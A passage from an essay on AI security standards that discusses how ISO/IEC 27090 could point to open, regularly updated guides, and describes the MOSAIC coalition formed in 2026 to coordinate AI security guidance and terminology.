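SC 27 already has a free committee document on cryptographic techniques and key lengths, which it asks its editors to update regularly. This document is the newer assessment that contradicted ISO/IEC 9798-5. If the standard's annex had referred readers to it instead of printing its own advice, the annex would not have gone out of date in the same way.

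The final draft of ISO/IEC 27090 points readers to other sources, with over 100 references by ISO27001security's count, but a long bibliography does not show a busy security team which source to trust this year. One named guide would be more useful.

Countries would give up control under this remedy, because they would vote on the standard but not on next month's version of the guide. The guide's editors could change a recommendation without asking anyone, and a volunteer project can lose its volunteers. Companies that sell security products could also try to get their own methods included. This lack of control would be hard to accept for requirements such as those in prEN 18282, because a company's legal position could change overnight. The risk is much smaller for guidance, which nobody is obliged to follow. Publishing a frozen copy every six months, with a list of changes, would solve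 most of the contract problems.

ISO and IEC could keep more control by maintaining the frequently changing content themselves. Their rules provide for maintenance agencies and for standards kept as databases, both designed for this purpose. Either would be slower than updating an open guide but faster than publishing a new edition. For ISO/IEC 27090, the open guide still looks like the better choice, provided the standard itself defines the terms.

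### MOSAIC

Such a standard could point to several guides, which do not always agree. On 21 April 2026, seven organizations that publish AI security guidance or train the people who use it formed Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination (MOSAIC) to coordinate their work. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) names them as OWASP, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security, the Coalition for Secure AI, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning and SANS, a security training organization.

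The group's members, who coordinate on GitHub, want to share what each is working on, agree on definitions of basic terms such as "safety", "security" and "risk", and set rules for admitting others. They do not plan to write another framework. OWASP's AI Exchange, which convened the meeting, also contributed a taxonomy that links matching terms and controls in different documents. A reader could use it to see that "model theft" in one guide and "model extraction" in another are the same thing.

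This takes little effort and could save people a lot of time. However, there is little evidence that conflicting guidance causes harm. The SANS Institute cites its own survey, in which 60% of organizations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats and 27% reported breaches linked to such gaps. Those figures concern skills and do not show how many breaches happened because two guides disagreed.

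MOSAIC is also quick partly because it has so far avoided the slow work of agreeing on wording. Its founders agreed in one afternoon to work together, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition of risk. If they want wording that all seven will use, they will need a way to settle objections, and they may end up with a small consensus process of their own.

ISO and IEC are not among MOSAIC's founders, although members of ITU attended the forum. Membership is open in principle to any mature initiative on AI security. Van der Veer, who helped found MOSAIC and has worked on ISO/IEC 27090, could make the connection, as could OWASP's *ISO Liaison Working Group*, which exists to link OWASP's practical guidance with ISO's standards. SC 27 could start by letting the shared taxonomy include the names and definitions of the threats in ISO/IEC 27090, which would cost ISO few sales. Otherwise,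 organizations that follow both MOSAIC's members and ISO/IEC will still have to work out where the terms differ.
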